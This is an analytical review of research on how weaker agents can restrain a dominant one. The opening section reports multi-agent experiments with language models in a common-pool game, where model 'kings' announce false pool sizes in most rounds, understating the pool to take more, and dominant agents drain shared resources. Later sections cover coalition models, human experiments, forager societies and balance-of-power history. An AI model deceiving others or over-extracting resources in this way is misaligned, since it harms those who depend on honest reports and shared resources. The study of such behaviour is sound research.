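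Under a king, GPT-5's weaker agents no longer took less to offset the powerful agent's withdrawals. In the first round, the king took 25.8 on average, slightly less than the boss, but the peasants took about 15.6 each. The group as a whole withdrew about 73, more than the pool could replace. Two annotators read samples of the models' reasoning and judged 90 per cent of the GPT-5 workers' explanations under a boss to be cooperative, but only 35 per cent of the peasants' explanations under a king. The peasants tended to argue that holding back was futile. Human peasants had also left less in the pool when they faced a king. In both cases, knowing that one member could take everything was enough to weaken cooperation among the rest.

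Borah attributes the fate of the pool largely to the dominant agent, citing a strong negative correlation (−0.86 across the 11 models) between how much of the remainder that agent took and how long the pool lasted. Some negative correlation is inevitable, since withdrawals empty the pool, and the GPT-5 runs show that the other agents could contribute to the collapse. In the ordinary king game with Gemini-3.1-Flash, by contrast, the king kept the pool from running out by making up for the peasants' excess. The peasants took more than a sustainable equal share in every round, while the king took less than that share in all but one.

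### Equal ability in unequal positions

In each of Borah's runs, all the agents were copies of the same model, and the experimenters assigned roles at random. The privileged player was therefore no better, on average, at planning, persuading or deceiving than the others, so differences between the games came from the position. This strengthens the design, but it also limits what we can infer about an agent that owes its power to greater capability. Such an agent might find moves that the others had not thought of. It would also have to win and keep its position, whereas the rules gave the king a secure one.

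The rules also removed most of what normally makes a strong agent careful. Borah's peasants could not talk to one another, agree on a joint response, fine the king or leave. They could only withdraw more. If all three had taken the full 30 in the first round, they could have emptied the pool in the second even if the king had taken nothing, depriving the king of most of its future income. But this would have ruined them too, and they had no way to threaten it beforehand. In the experiments with fines, where weak members could punish the strong one, groups with a strong member cooperated about as well as groups of equals. The games differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the fines. Repeating the king game with a fine or an exit for the peasants would be a more direct test.

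Misreporting is closer to an advantage in capability, since it lets the king act on information the others lack. In the six main models, kings announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. The prompt had told them that the figure need not be true, so this does not show that they would deceive without that permission. Most kings understated the pool, which encouraged the peasants to take less and left more for the king. Across those models, the pool lasted 0.7 rounds less than with an ordinary king, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The king's share of the remainder rose significantly and payoffs became less equal, so deception mainly affected how the pool was divided before it collapsed.

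Bone and colleagues describe a human experiment that supports the same conclusion. Senior players proposed how much their junior partners should contribute and could punish them for refusing. The juniors resisted when they could see that the senior was exploiting them, and complied more often when they had incomplete information about the senior's earnings. But recognising a deception helps only players who can act on it. In Borah's study, o4-mini identified every false announcement in a separate test of 50 questions. In the game itself, where o4-mini peasants had no way to penalise a lying king, all five pools collapsed, after 1.2 rounds on average. However, the model often ruined the pool even among equals.

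## Coalitions and the point at which they can no longer win

The peasants in Borah's games had no way to join forces against their king. Agents who can join forces must still be stronger together than the agent they oppose, and each must expect to be safe from its allies once the common enemy is gone.

### Strong enough and self-enforcing

*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) models agents who each have a fixed amount of power. A coalition's power is the sum of its members' powers, and a coalition with more than half of the total can permanently remove everyone else. Its members can then turn on one another in the same way, because nobody can make binding promises about later rounds. When the removals stop, the remaining coalition rules and divides a prize among its members in proportion to their power.

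A ruling coalition must be strong enough to win and also self-enforcing, meaning that no smaller group within it could remove the other members and then hold together itself. To check this, one has to start with the smallest groups and work up.

A single agent is self-enforcing because it has no ally to betray it. A coalition of two agents with unequal power is not self-enforcing, because the stronger one has more than half of their combined power and does better by removing its partner and keeping the whole prize.

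Three agents can hold one another in check without outside enforcement. Suppose their powers are 3, 4 and 5, and call each agent by its power. None of them has more than half of the total of 12. The 3 and the 4 could together remove the 5, but the 4 would then remove the 3. The 3 foresees this and refuses. Neither the 3 nor the 4 will join the 5, because the 5 would then remove its partner, so all three are safe.

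When several coalitions are both strong enough to win and self-enforcing, the one with the least total power forms. Any two coalitions that each hold more than half of the power must have a member in common, and that member gets a larger share of the prize in the coalition where its partners are weaker.

Among agents of nearly equal power, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on are self-enforcing. In a group of four, five or six, the strongest three have a majority and can stay together after removing the others. In a group of seven, three are not enough, and a majority of four, five or six would itself break up, so no one tries to remove the others. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that adding or losing a single member makes any self-enforcing coalition unstable. If one of seven such allies dies, three of the remaining six can remove the rest. A strong agent that removes one member may therefore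 both weaken the others and set them against each other.

### One strong agent against three weaker ones

If a fourth agent with a power of 10 joins three agents with powers of 3, 4 and 5, the original three will remove it, because they have a combined power of 12 and can form a stable coalition without it. The strongest agent cannot save itself by offering two of the others a place in a smaller coalition, because it is stronger than any two of them together and they know it would remove them next. Each of the three also gets a larger share of the prize by removing it. The agent with a power of 3, for example, gets 25 per cent (3/12) instead of the 14 per cent (3/22) it would get if all four stayed.

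If the agent with power 10 had 13 instead, it would hold more than half of the new total of 25, so it would remove the others and rule alone. The other three have a combined power of 12, so they can remove a fourth agent with any power between 5 and 12, but one with more than 12 takes everything. Because growing from 11 to 13 is enough to turn an agent that would be removed into the sole ruler, the others have a reason to strike before it gets there.

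Below that line, extra power can be a handicap. In another of Acemoglu and colleagues' examples, five agents have powers of 2, 10, 15, 20 and 21, and the strongest rules together with the 2 and the 20. If the strongest had a power of 40 instead of 21, the 2 and the 20 would no longer be safe with it, and the 10, the 15 and the 20 would remove it. But a strong agent is not always the target. When four agents have powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the 4 and the 7 can safely share power with the 10 because together they outweigh it, so these three remove the 2.

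*Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) gives an example in which the weaker agents could together defeat the strongest but do not. Four agents have powers of 20, 11, 7 and 3. The three weaker agents have a combined power of 21, which is enough to beat the strongest. But the second-strongest agent is more powerful than the two weakest combined and would remove them as soon as the strongest had gone, so they refuse to join it. No smaller coalition that includes the strongest agent is safe either, so all four stay, and the strongest keeps 49 per cent of the prize.

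By simple addition, the three could win until the strongest agent's power passed 21, but their coalition already fails as a threat to remove it when its power is 20. Inequality among the weaker agents protects the strongest one. In the group of 3, 4 and 5, the 5 is weaker than its two partners combined, but in this group the 11 is not.

In the model, the agent with strength 20 cannot take over either, because it needs more than half of the total strength of 41 and no other agent will help it. But this safeguard depends on counting every agent that does not support a takeover as opposing it. In an actual fight, the agents with strengths 7 and 3 would have to join the defense. They have little reason to, because the strongest agent will remove them if it wins and the agent with strength 11 will remove them if the strongest loses. If only the agent with strength 3 stays out, the defenders have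 a combined strength of 18 and lose.

### Making allies safe for one another

Acemoglu and colleagues show that the difficulty disappears if agents can bind themselves to act as one. The coalition with the smallest total above half then rules, even if its members would otherwise have turned on each other. Here that coalition is the 11, the 7 and the 3. However, Hobbes's objection that agreements give no security without someone to enforce them applies, since no one in the model could enforce such a pact.

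The strongest ally can also make itself less dangerous by giving away some of its power. Suppose the agent with 11 units gives one to the agent with 3, so that the three allies now have 10, 7 and 4, still 21 in total. None of them outweighs the other two combined, so they can remove the agent with 20 without fearing that one of them will then overpower the others. All three gain. The strongest ally's share of the prize rises from 27 per cent to 48 per cent (10/21), and the weakest ally's rises from 7 per cent to 19 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a transfer like this is available whenever the whole group would otherwise stay together and the smallest winning coalition has at least three members. They compare it to giving up one's guns to be accepted as a partner. The transfer must come before the attack and must be irreversible, which may be harder to arrange for skill or knowledge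 than for guns.

The outcome also depends on what happens to the losers. Jandoc (2016), in *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation*, considers a version of the model in which losers survive and can join later coalitions, so no betrayal is final. If the 11 turned on the 7 and the 3, those two could go back to the 20. Jandoc argues that any coalition with a majority can form under these conditions, and that when members share in proportion to their power, the one with the smallest majority will form. This stability is weaker than in the original model, because it depends on every breakaway being reversible. But the result suggests that weak agents can combine more easily where defeat is not fatal.

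Requiring a larger majority for every removal can make an agent less safe. Under simple majority rule, agents with power 3, 4 and 5 are safe from one another. If a removal requires more than 58 per cent of the power, the 4 can no longer remove the 3 once the 5 is gone, because it has only 57 per cent of their combined power. The 3 can therefore safely join the 4, and together they have just over 58 per cent of the original 12, so they remove the 5.

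### When the stronger side can lose

In the model so far, a side with 21 always beats a side with 20. Polborn and Polborn drop this assumption. They use a contest success function, a formula that turns the two sides' strengths into each side's chance of winning. A side of strength *a* beats a side of strength *d* with probability

*a*ᵅ/(*a*ᵅ + *d*ᵅ).

The exponent *α* measures how strongly the outcome depends on strength. When *α* is 1, a side with two thirds of the total strength wins two thirds of the time. As *α* rises, the stronger side becomes nearly certain to win, as in the original model.

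Suppose ten agents, each with a power of 1, face a single strong agent. The table gives their chance of winning if all ten fight and if only five do.

| | *α* = 1 | *α* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten against a 5 | 67% | 80% |
| Five against a 5 | 50% | 50% |
| Ten against a 20 | 33% | 20% |
| Five against a 20 | 20% | 6% |

The weaker agents' chance of winning no longer drops suddenly to zero at some point. Even against an agent twice as strong as all of them together, they win one fight in five when *α* is 2. Whether that is enough to restrain the strong agent depends on what it has to lose. Polborn and Polborn assume that in peacetime each agent gets a share of the prize equal to its share of the total power. With *α* at 2, an agent of power 5 facing a united coalition of power 10 gets a third of the prize in peace but has only a 20 per cent chance of taking everything in war, so it does better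 to keep the peace. An agent of power 20 facing the same coalition gets two thirds in peace and has an 80 per cent chance of taking everything in war, so it attacks.

Polborn and Polborn prove this rule for three agents. When *α* is above 1, an agent stronger than the other two combined gains by attacking them, while one weaker than the other two combined loses by attacking if they unite. The original model's dividing line therefore still holds, but it now separates attacking from keeping the peace. Their calculation leaves out losses from fighting and any dislike of risk, which would both make a strong agent more cautious. An agent that already holds two thirds of the total might well not risk it for an 80 per cent chance of winning the rest.

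Cohesion matters more than the table suggests, because a strong agent may be able to choose its fights. Suppose the agent with power 5 attacks the ten weaker agents one after another while the others stay out. With *α* at 2, it wins each fight 96 per cent of the time and all ten fights 68 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent against all of them at once. Attacking is then worthwhile, although the agent has only half of their combined power. These figures assume that it suffers no losses along the way. With *α* at 1, the same campaign would succeed only 16 per cent of the time, so fighting opponents one at a time helps only where concentrated force has a real advantage.

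Polborn and Polborn's historical example is the Soviet leadership after Lenin's death in 1924, when few observers would have called Stalin the most powerful of the seven leaders. He first allied with Kamenev and Zinoviev against Trotsky. He then broke with both of them and expelled them with the help of Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky, while Trotsky stood aside. Stalin removed Trotsky next, and by 1930 he had removed his three remaining allies too.

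### How chance breaks up a stable group

Agents of strength 3, 4 and 5 stay at peace when the stronger side always wins, because the weaker partner in any betrayal is certain to be the next victim. When outcomes are uncertain, being the weaker partner may be worth the risk. With *α* at 2, the 4 and the 5 together beat the 3 nine times in ten. The 4 knows that the 5 will then attack it, but it wins that second fight 39 per cent of the time. This gives the 4 a 35 per cent chance of ending up with everything, slightly better than the third of the prize it gets in peace, so it joins the 5.

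Higher values of *α* end that alliance but create another danger. Polborn and Polborn let an agent attack alone and leave the third to decide whether to join in. Suppose *α* is 4 and the 4 attacks the 5. The 3 would have preferred peace, in which it gets 25 per cent, but the attack has ruled that out. If it stays out, it will probably face the 5 next and has a 15 per cent chance of surviving both rounds. If it helps the 4, its chance is 19 per cent, so it helps. Because the 4 can count on this, attacking raises its own prospects from 33 per cent to 60.

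Polborn and Polborn prove that this happens for any three unequal agents, none of them stronger than the other two combined, once *α* is high enough. Making victory almost certain for the stronger side therefore does not restore the stability of the original model. In that model a winning coalition had to agree to an attack beforehand, whereas here one agent can attack without that agreement.

Polborn and Polborn find that three agents rarely stay at peace. Peace requires a moderate value of *α* and marked differences in power, usually with the two weaker agents together only slightly stronger than the strongest. Near-equality is especially unstable, since any two of three equals gain by attacking the third. When two agents fight, the third either helps the weaker side or stays out, and a sufficiently weak agent always stays out. That would hurt a coalition of many small members, although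 Polborn and Polborn analyse only groups of three.

Making war more destructive may not preserve peace. In one example, agents with 10, 40 and 50 per cent of the power are at peace when fighting destroys nothing. If fights between well-matched sides destroy much of the prize, the strongest agent can eliminate the weakest with little loss because they are unevenly matched. The middle agent lets this happen because it expects to be safe afterwards, when a war between the two survivors would be too destructive for either to start.

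The same formula gives a different result for the 20, 11, 7 and 3. Suppose *α* is 2 and the three weaker agents attack the 20. If they win, the 11 fights the other two, and if those two win, they fight each other. The 7 now has a 20 per cent chance of ending up with everything, which is more than its peacetime share of 17 per cent, so it has a reason to join the attack. The 3 has only a 4 per cent chance, which is less than its peacetime share of 7 per cent, so it still prefers to stay out. Without the 3, the attackers' chance of beating the 20 falls from 52 to 45 per cent.

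### When agents can seize one another's power

Both models keep each agent's power fixed until someone removes it. But an agent can become stronger by seizing land, money or weapons from others. *Pillage and property* (Jordan, 2006) models Hobbesian anarchy as a pillage game, in which any coalition can rob a less powerful one without losing anything and is certain to succeed. Power depends on what each agent currently holds, so every robbery changes who can rob whom next.

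In the version where power is simply wealth, three agents holding 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 can keep one another in check. The richest could rob either of the others if the third stood aside, but it would then hold 3/4 and could rob the third too. If the third agent foresees this, it defends the victim, and together they exactly match the richest agent. Jordan calls such an arrangement an endogenous balance of power, because it arises from the holdings themselves and needs no outside enforcer. If the richest agent had slightly more than half, the other two could not stop it, and each robbery would make it stronger.

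Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, consider states that each want as much as possible of a divisible resource, which they also use to fight. No outside authority enforces agreements. Niou and Ordeshook conclude that anarchy is stable in at least one such world, if only an abstract one.

A system is stable if every state survives, and its resources are stable if every state also keeps what it has. According to Polborn and Polborn, stability in Niou and Ordeshook's model requires one agent to control exactly half of the resources. As in the pillage game, this is because the others can match an agent that holds half but cannot defeat it, and none of them can safely let it gain any more.

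A weak state might use this to survive by giving up some of its resources. In the example of states with 3, 4, 5 and 10 units, if the states with 10 and 4 are about to attack the state with 3, the weakest state can hand one unit to the strongest, which then has exactly half of the total of 22. Any further gain would make the strongest state stronger than all the others together, so the state with 4 now has as much to fear from the attack as the weakest state does and should back out. The weakest state has lost a third of its resources but still exists.

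| Model | What happens to losers | Who wins a fight | When a group stays as it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | The winners remove them for good | The stronger side | No winning part of it could hold together |
| Polborn and Polborn | The winners remove them for good | Either side, with odds set by strength | Rarely, and only with unequal powers |
| Jordan | They lose property, and with it power | The stronger side | Holdings balance, as with 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 |
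| Niou and Ordeshook | They lose some or all of their resources | The stronger side | One agent has exactly half |

The models disagree about what happens to the strongest agent when it has less than half of the total power. If power is fixed and removal is final, agents with powers of 3, 4 and 5 can remove a fourth with a power of 10. If resources can change hands, the balance may instead depend on an agent with close to half. A balance at exactly half is delicate because everyone must measure power precisely and agree on the result. The models agree that an agent with more power than all the others together gains by attacking them, except in Polborn and Polborn's model when *α* is 1 or less and greater strength brings no extra advantage in battle.

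### Whether people form the predicted coalitions

These predictions require the weakest agents to see two moves ahead and turn down an immediate gain. Jandoc and Juarez (2019), in *An Experimental Study of Self-Enforcing Coalitions*, tested whether people do this. They had 132 students in Hawaii play a version of Acemoglu and colleagues' game in groups of three, with powers of 20, 35 and 45 and usually a $5 prize. Players took turns proposing coalitions, and the proposed members voted on them. After two practice rounds, the students played 12 or 13 games for money, with new partners and new powers each time.

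No player had a majority alone, so the model predicts that all three will share the prize. This happened in about 30 per cent of the early games and 40 per cent of the later ones. In the first few games, more than half of the groups ended with a single winner. Typically, a stronger player invited the player with 20 to help remove the third player, and then removed the player with 20 as well.

About half of the players with 20 accepted such invitations, which made them worth sending. Players with 35 proposed a pair with the player with 20 in 73 per cent of cases, and earned $2.84 on average from that proposal, compared with $1.80 from proposing that all three share. Players with 20 proposed sharing among all three 60 per cent of the time, and did so more often as they gained experience. The stronger players' greed was therefore a sensible response to the weaker players' shortsightedness, and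 it became less profitable as the weaker players learned.

Larger prizes may have helped too. When the last game was worth $50, 62 per cent of groups shared among all three, compared with 40 per cent when it was worth $5 or $20. With only 11 sessions to compare, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.26), although a statistical model of the individual games found a significant effect for the $50 prize. The students could also learn from losing everything in one game because they played again in the next, whereas an agent in the model would be removed for good.

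*Too Big to Prevail* (Ke, Morath and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which people did better at avoiding a dangerous partner. The researchers put 240 participants in Wuhan into groups of four, each with three weak players who had 4 votes apiece and a strong player who had either 7 or 9. A coalition needed a majority of the votes to win the prize. In one version, the coalition's members decided how to divide the prize only after winning it, and any division needed more than two thirds of the coalition's votes. A strong player with 9 votes could therefore impose a division on a single weak partner, because 9 of their 13 votes was enough, but a strong player with 7 could not, because 7 of 11 was too few.

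Strong players got into the winning coalition 93 per cent of the time when they had 7 votes, but only 49 per cent when they had 9. Their average share of the prize fell from 47 to 32 per cent. With the strong player at 9 votes, the three weak players made up about half of the winning coalitions. The two extra votes did not hurt strong players when everyone had to agree on a binding division at the outset. Strong players were then in the winning coalition 86 per cent of the time with 7 votes and 95 per cent with 9. The weak players were therefore avoiding the strong player's freedom to take everything later, rather than its strength as such.

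Letting players send messages before the coalition formed did not help strong players with 9 votes. These players broke more than half of their promises about the division by later proposing a smaller share for their partners. Weak players who still paired up with one of them got 29 per cent of the prize on average, compared with a third each in a coalition of three weak players.

The rules of this experiment made it easy for the weak players to trust one another. They were equally strong, so an even division was the obvious one. Each also had a veto, because any two of them had exactly two thirds of their coalition's votes and needed slightly more to cut out the third. Players with 11, 7 and 3 votes would have neither advantage. The strong player also could not win alone, because it had at most 9 of the 21 votes. With 13 votes it would have had a majority by itself, however much the other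 three trusted one another.

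## Acting together against a strong member

Even when a coalition could win and would stay together, someone has to oppose the strong member first, and acting first or with too few others can be fatal.

### Why members hold back

Suppose ten villagers face a bully, and at least seven of them must join in to drive the bully out. Success brings a benefit of 3 to every villager, including those who stayed at home, and joining brings a loss of 1. Joining leaves a villager better off only if exactly six others join. If more do, the bully is driven out anyway, and if fewer do, the attempt still fails. If each of the other nine is two-thirds likely to join, the chance of exactly six is 27 per cent. Joining then adds an average benefit of 0.82, which is less than the loss of 1, so everyone stays at home. Real risings are usually harder than this, since people who join a failed one tend to suffer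 more than those who join a successful one.

Free-riding and fear need different remedies. A group can reduce free-riding by punishing shirkers or by making it safer to take part. Fear lessens only when members have reason to expect one another to act, which private knowledge does not give them. Every villager may hate the bully and still stay indoors because none of them knows that the others feel the same. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. News of a private beating may anger each neighbour who hears it, but when the bully beats someone at the village well, each neighbour also sees that the others know.

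People do act together despite this, in foraging bands as well as in industrial societies. To explain why, Price, Cosmides and Tooby (2002) proposed that people have evolved a desire to punish free riders, and that this desire is stronger in those who expect to contribute more themselves.

### How foraging bands restrain would-be rulers

Nomadic foragers face this problem without police or courts. The best-known study of how they cope is *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (Boehm, Barclay and colleagues, 1993), an article by the anthropologist Christopher Boehm with comments by other scholars. Boehm searched published ethnographies for cases of people deliberately restraining those who tried to dominate them, and drew on 48 small-scale societies of foragers, gardeners and herders. He concluded that adult men in these societies appear equal because followers jointly dominate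 their leaders, an arrangement he called a reverse dominance hierarchy.

The followers usually begin with gossip, criticism and ridicule. The ethnographer Richard Lee found that the !Kung of the Kalahari belittled a successful hunter's kill to stop him from becoming proud. If mockery fails, people ignore the offender's orders, and may then depose him or move away without him.

Killing is the last resort. Boehm cites reports that Aboriginal groups in Arnhem Land, Australia, killed aggressive men who tried to dominate them, and that the !Kung executed "extremely aggressive men". The Iliaura, also in Australia, handed over a quarrelsome man with a reputation for strong magic to be killed by a vengeance party from a neighbouring people. In one !Kung case that Lee recorded, the community ambushed a man who had killed three people. All the men shot him with poisoned arrows as he lay dying, and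 after his death the women joined them in stabbing the body with spears. Because everyone took part, his relatives had no single killer to blame.

Boehm notes that a community can readily kill a bully who has no bodyguards or loyal police, so a strong man with even a small armed following is much safer. He adds that where clans feud, outsiders who kill an aggressive man face retaliation from his relatives, although his own clan can kill him without starting a feud.

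The survey is good evidence that groups can restrain a strong member, but poor evidence of how often they succeed. Boehm collected cases in which ethnographers had described restraint, and nobody has a matching count of cases in which a bully went unchecked. It is also hard to judge people's intentions from someone else's field notes. Boehm left out the Gebusi of New Guinea, who killed supposed sorcerers, because their ethnographer doubted that they were consciously singling out aggressive people. The cases are recent, too, and anthropologists still dispute how equal foragers were before farming.

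Others have explained the same equality without coalitions. Morton Fried, whose work Boehm discusses, pointed out that nomads cannot accumulate much property, so would-be rulers have little wealth on which to build power. Boehm replied that equality also appears among settled people and in very different environments. More recently, in Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought*, the anthropologist Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes explains that among the Hadza of Tanzania, people with plenty of food share it because those around them demand some, often one person at a time. Boehm also cites James Woodburn's observation that a Hadza man can kill an oppressor by stealth, alone and at little risk. Some of what looks like the power of a coalition may therefore come from each person's ability to kill any other, which Hobbes had already pointed out.

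### Weapons, numbers and the square law

Ganging up may have become easier for humans than for other apes once humans could kill from a distance. The biologist Paul Bingham made this case in *Human Uniqueness: A General Theory*, arguing that accurate throwing and clubbing let groups enforce cooperation among people who were not kin. Only a few attackers can get within arm's reach of an opponent, but many can throw stones at once from farther away. A later paper along the same lines, *Human Uniqueness, Self-Interest and Social Cooperation*, holds that when people can use violence at little risk to themselves, coercing others benefits them immediately in many situations, so punishers need no further reward.

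The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out the mathematics of numbers in battle in 1916, and Johnson and MacKay (2015), in *Fight the power*, apply it to early human conflict. Where fighters can meet only one against one, as in a narrow pass, a side's strength is the skill of its members multiplied by their number. This is the linear law. Where everyone can attack at once, each side loses fighters at a rate that depends on how many opponents it faces. If *m* fighters of skill *a* face *n* fighters of skill *b*, then

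d*m*/d*t* = −*bn* and d*n*/d*t* = −*am*.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

*a*(*m*₀² − *m*²) = *b*(*n*₀² − *n*²),

where *m*₀ and *n*₀ are the starting numbers. The first side wins if *am*₀² is greater than *bn*₀², so strength grows with the square of numbers. This is the square law.

How strong an agent must be to defeat a group depends heavily on which law applies. Ten people of skill 1 can beat a single opponent with a skill of up to 10 under the linear law, and up to 100 under the square law. Lanchester's equations describe large forces, so for a lone fighter *n* has to stand for its remaining fighting power. Suppose the opponent has a skill of 50 and the square law holds. If all ten attack together, they win but lose about three people. If they attack one at a time, the opponent beats all ten and still has 89 per cent of its fighting power.

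The square law also makes joining in less dangerous. When a group outnumbers equally skilled enemies by three to one and fights to the end, each member has a one in three chance of dying under the linear law but only about one in 18 under the square law. At ten to one, the chances are one in ten and about one in 200. Because the risk is lower, members have less reason to leave the fighting to others.

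Johnson and MacKay acknowledge that there is little evidence for the square law in real battles, and that most results look closer to the linear law. They attribute this partly to the weaker side's efforts to avoid being surrounded. In 1866 about two thousand Sioux surrounded 81 American cavalrymen and killed them all. The next year a thousand Sioux attacked some 30 soldiers and civilians behind a ring of wagons, but they came up a narrow ravine where only the front ranks could shoot, and the defenders drove them off with new rifles. An outnumbered agent that can choose where to fight may only need to be as strong as the few opponents who can reach it at once.

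Distance weapons pose a further problem for Bingham's theory. They make it easier to kill a strong member, but they also help that member kill whoever organises the opposition.

### How alliances grow and why bystanders help

Members of a band can form a coalition without planning it. *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* (Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose, 2008) simulated groups whose members differed widely in fighting ability and came into conflict in random pairs. Others who noticed a fight could join either side, and were more likely to help those they liked. A side's strength was its members' average ability multiplied by the square of their number, and its chance of winning was its share of the two sides' combined strength. A fighter of ability 5 therefore beats one of ability 10 a third of the time alone, and two thirds of the time with a helper of ability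 5. After each fight, those who had won together liked one another more and opponents liked one another less. These feelings faded with time.

Small increases in group size, in how many fights members noticed, or in how long they remembered them could make the simulated groups jump from having no alliances to having at least one whose members always supported one another. If the young also took on the friendships of a parent or role model, a single alliance could absorb the whole group within several generations. Its members then did about equally well despite large differences in strength. Gavrilets and colleagues suggest that growing human intelligence could have caused such a jump among our ancestors. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* reports a similar jump in another model, in which language plays a role.

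In some runs, the alliance was fairly stable while at least one outsider remained to fight, but once it included everyone, quarrels among its members soon broke it up. The simulated apes also never weigh costs against benefits, so they cannot decide to free-ride. Gavrilets and colleagues defend this by arguing that apes and early humans could not have done the calculations that game theory requires. That is reasonable for apes, but the model cannot show how a group would overcome free-riding among members who do weigh costs and benefits.

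Gavrilets's *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome* (2012) examines why a bystander would intervene. In its model, stronger members take resources from weaker ones, and a third member who sees this may help the victim. The helper gains nothing from the fight itself, but all members compete to reproduce. A member's reproductive success is *R*ᵝ divided by the sum of everyone's *R*ᵝ, where *R* is the member's resources and *β* measures how much the richest are favoured. When *β* is above 1, a bully who grows richer at a victim's expense also harms everybody else.

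Suppose four members have 2 units each and *β* is 2. Each has a quarter of the total success (4/16). If a bully takes 1 unit from a victim, a bystander's share falls to 22 per cent (4/18), even though the bystander has lost no units. In a group of ten, the bystander's share falls only from 10 to 9.5 per cent, so the motive to act against the bully is weaker in larger groups.

In the simulations, this motive was enough to make helping evolve and to greatly reduce bullying, though some persisted. But helping had to be very effective. Gavrilets gives the required exponent as 3 or more, so two partners together must be at least eight times as strong as their average member. Under the square law they would be only four times as strong, and in real fights the advantage seems to be even smaller. More than one helper would make the condition easier to meet.

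### A ruler who wrongs one group at a time

A band is small enough for everyone to know whom a bully has hurt. In a larger society, a ruler can wrong one group while leaving another alone, and the second group may see no reason to object. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) models this as a coordination problem among citizens.

The model has a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler decides whether to wrong one or both groups, and the groups then decide simultaneously whether to resist. Resistance succeeds only if both groups resist. Suppose holding office is worth 4 to the ruler, and each group has 8. The ruler wrongs B by taking 3 from it, of which the ruler gets 2 and 1 is wasted. Each group that resists loses 1 by doing so. If both resist, the ruler loses office and B keeps the 3.

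| After the ruler wrongs B | Ruler | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group resists | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Only A resists | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Only B resists | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

A does better by staying out, whatever B does. B knows this and submits, because it would get 4 by resisting alone and gets 5 by submitting. The ruler gets 6 by wronging B, compared with 4 for respecting both groups. Repeating these choices in every period is also an equilibrium, known as divide and rule.

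A ruler who takes from both groups at once is in more danger. If the ruler takes 3 from each, each group has 5 when both submit and 7 when both resist. Resistance is then a stag hunt, in which each group will resist if it expects the other to, so a careful ruler takes from only one group.

When the same parties meet repeatedly, A may have a reason to defend B. Suppose both groups follow the rule that they will resist any wrong to either of them, and that if one fails to do so, neither will ever help the other again. After such a failure, the ruler would plunder both. If A helps B, it gets 7 now and 8 in every later period. If it refuses, it gets 8 now and 5 in every later period. Helping is better for A if its discount factor is at least 0.25. If the ruler offers A one of the units taken from B, the threshold rises to 0.4.

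These thresholds assume that A expects the ruler to turn on it at some point. If the ruler pays A every period and A trusts the ruler never to turn on it, A gets 9 a period under divide and rule and would get only 8 under a ruler who respects everyone, so being more patient doesn't make A more willing to help B.

The groups also have to agree on what counts as a wrong. B will resist only if it thinks A is sufficiently likely to do the same. Let *p* be the chance, in B's eyes, that A joins, and *s* the chance that the two win if both resist. B does better by resisting when

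*p* × *s* > 1/3.

If the two groups are certain to win together, B needs to be only a little more than one-third sure of A. If they would win half the time, B needs to be more than two-thirds sure. If their chance of winning is below one in three, no amount of trust is enough. So strength and coordination can make up for each other only within limits.

A written constitution or a well-known custom can raise *p* by establishing in advance, for both groups, which acts call for resistance. Weingast's historical example is England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. The later Stuart kings had attacked one party, the Whigs, with the support of the other, the Tories. James II then turned on the Tories too, and the parties combined to remove him. The Declaration of Rights that followed listed what monarchs could not do. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, extend the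 idea to legal order in general, which they trace to public rules that help ordinary people coordinate punishment.

Officials face a similar problem when a ruler orders them to abuse someone. Dragu and Polborn (2013) argue in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* that human rights laws can lead each official to expect the others to refuse, provided the laws are common knowledge. Publicising such a law may therefore matter even where no court will enforce it.

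*Coordinating Collective Resistance Through Communication And Repeated Interaction* reports a laboratory test of Weingast's game. Two players could defeat a leader's divide-and-conquer attempts only if both paid to resist. Letting them talk before a single game reduced the leader's wrongs at least as much as repeating the game without talk. Self-interested players would be expected to ignore such talk, since the favoured one still gains by not resisting. The talk seems to have worked by showing players who was willing to pay to punish a wrong.

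### Whether states combine against the strongest

States have no ruler above them, so only other states can stop one that grows too strong. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz held that they reliably do so. In this view, hegemony, the dominance of one state over the rest, has led to a balancing coalition in every century we know of. Most of the evidence for this had come from modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler.

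In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) examined eight cases spanning more than two thousand years and found failed attempts at balancing in all of them. In 853 BC about a dozen kings halted an Assyrian army at Qarqar in Syria, but their coalition lasted little more than a decade, and Assyria went on to dominate the region. Around 200 BC, several Greek states called in Rome against their stronger neighbours, and Rome ended up ruling them all. In China, the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals between 230 and 221 BC, after generations in which they had repeatedly allied against it and fallen out.

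Eight failures are enough to refute a universal law, as Wohlforth and colleagues point out, but they do not show how often balancing succeeds. Measuring that would require counting the would-be hegemons that coalitions stopped early, which leave fewer traces. The companion volume, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), *The Balance of Power in World History*, concludes from a wider survey that systems of several great powers have often given way to dominance by one. The political scientist Daniel Nexon reviewed this and three other books in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009). He reported that strong versions of Waltz's theory could not survive their combined evidence, though he thought a weak version might.

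Free-riding explains part of the failure, since each threatened state would rather have its neighbours do the fighting. Kaufman and colleagues stress two other conditions that make hegemony likely. The first is that a conqueror can govern what it takes well enough for each conquest to add to its strength, as in Jordan's pillage game. The second is that the system has fixed borders, so no new great power can enter from outside. Neither condition held for long in Europe, where would-be hegemons struggled to absorb their conquests and Britain, Russia and later the United States could bring in strength from beyond the continent.

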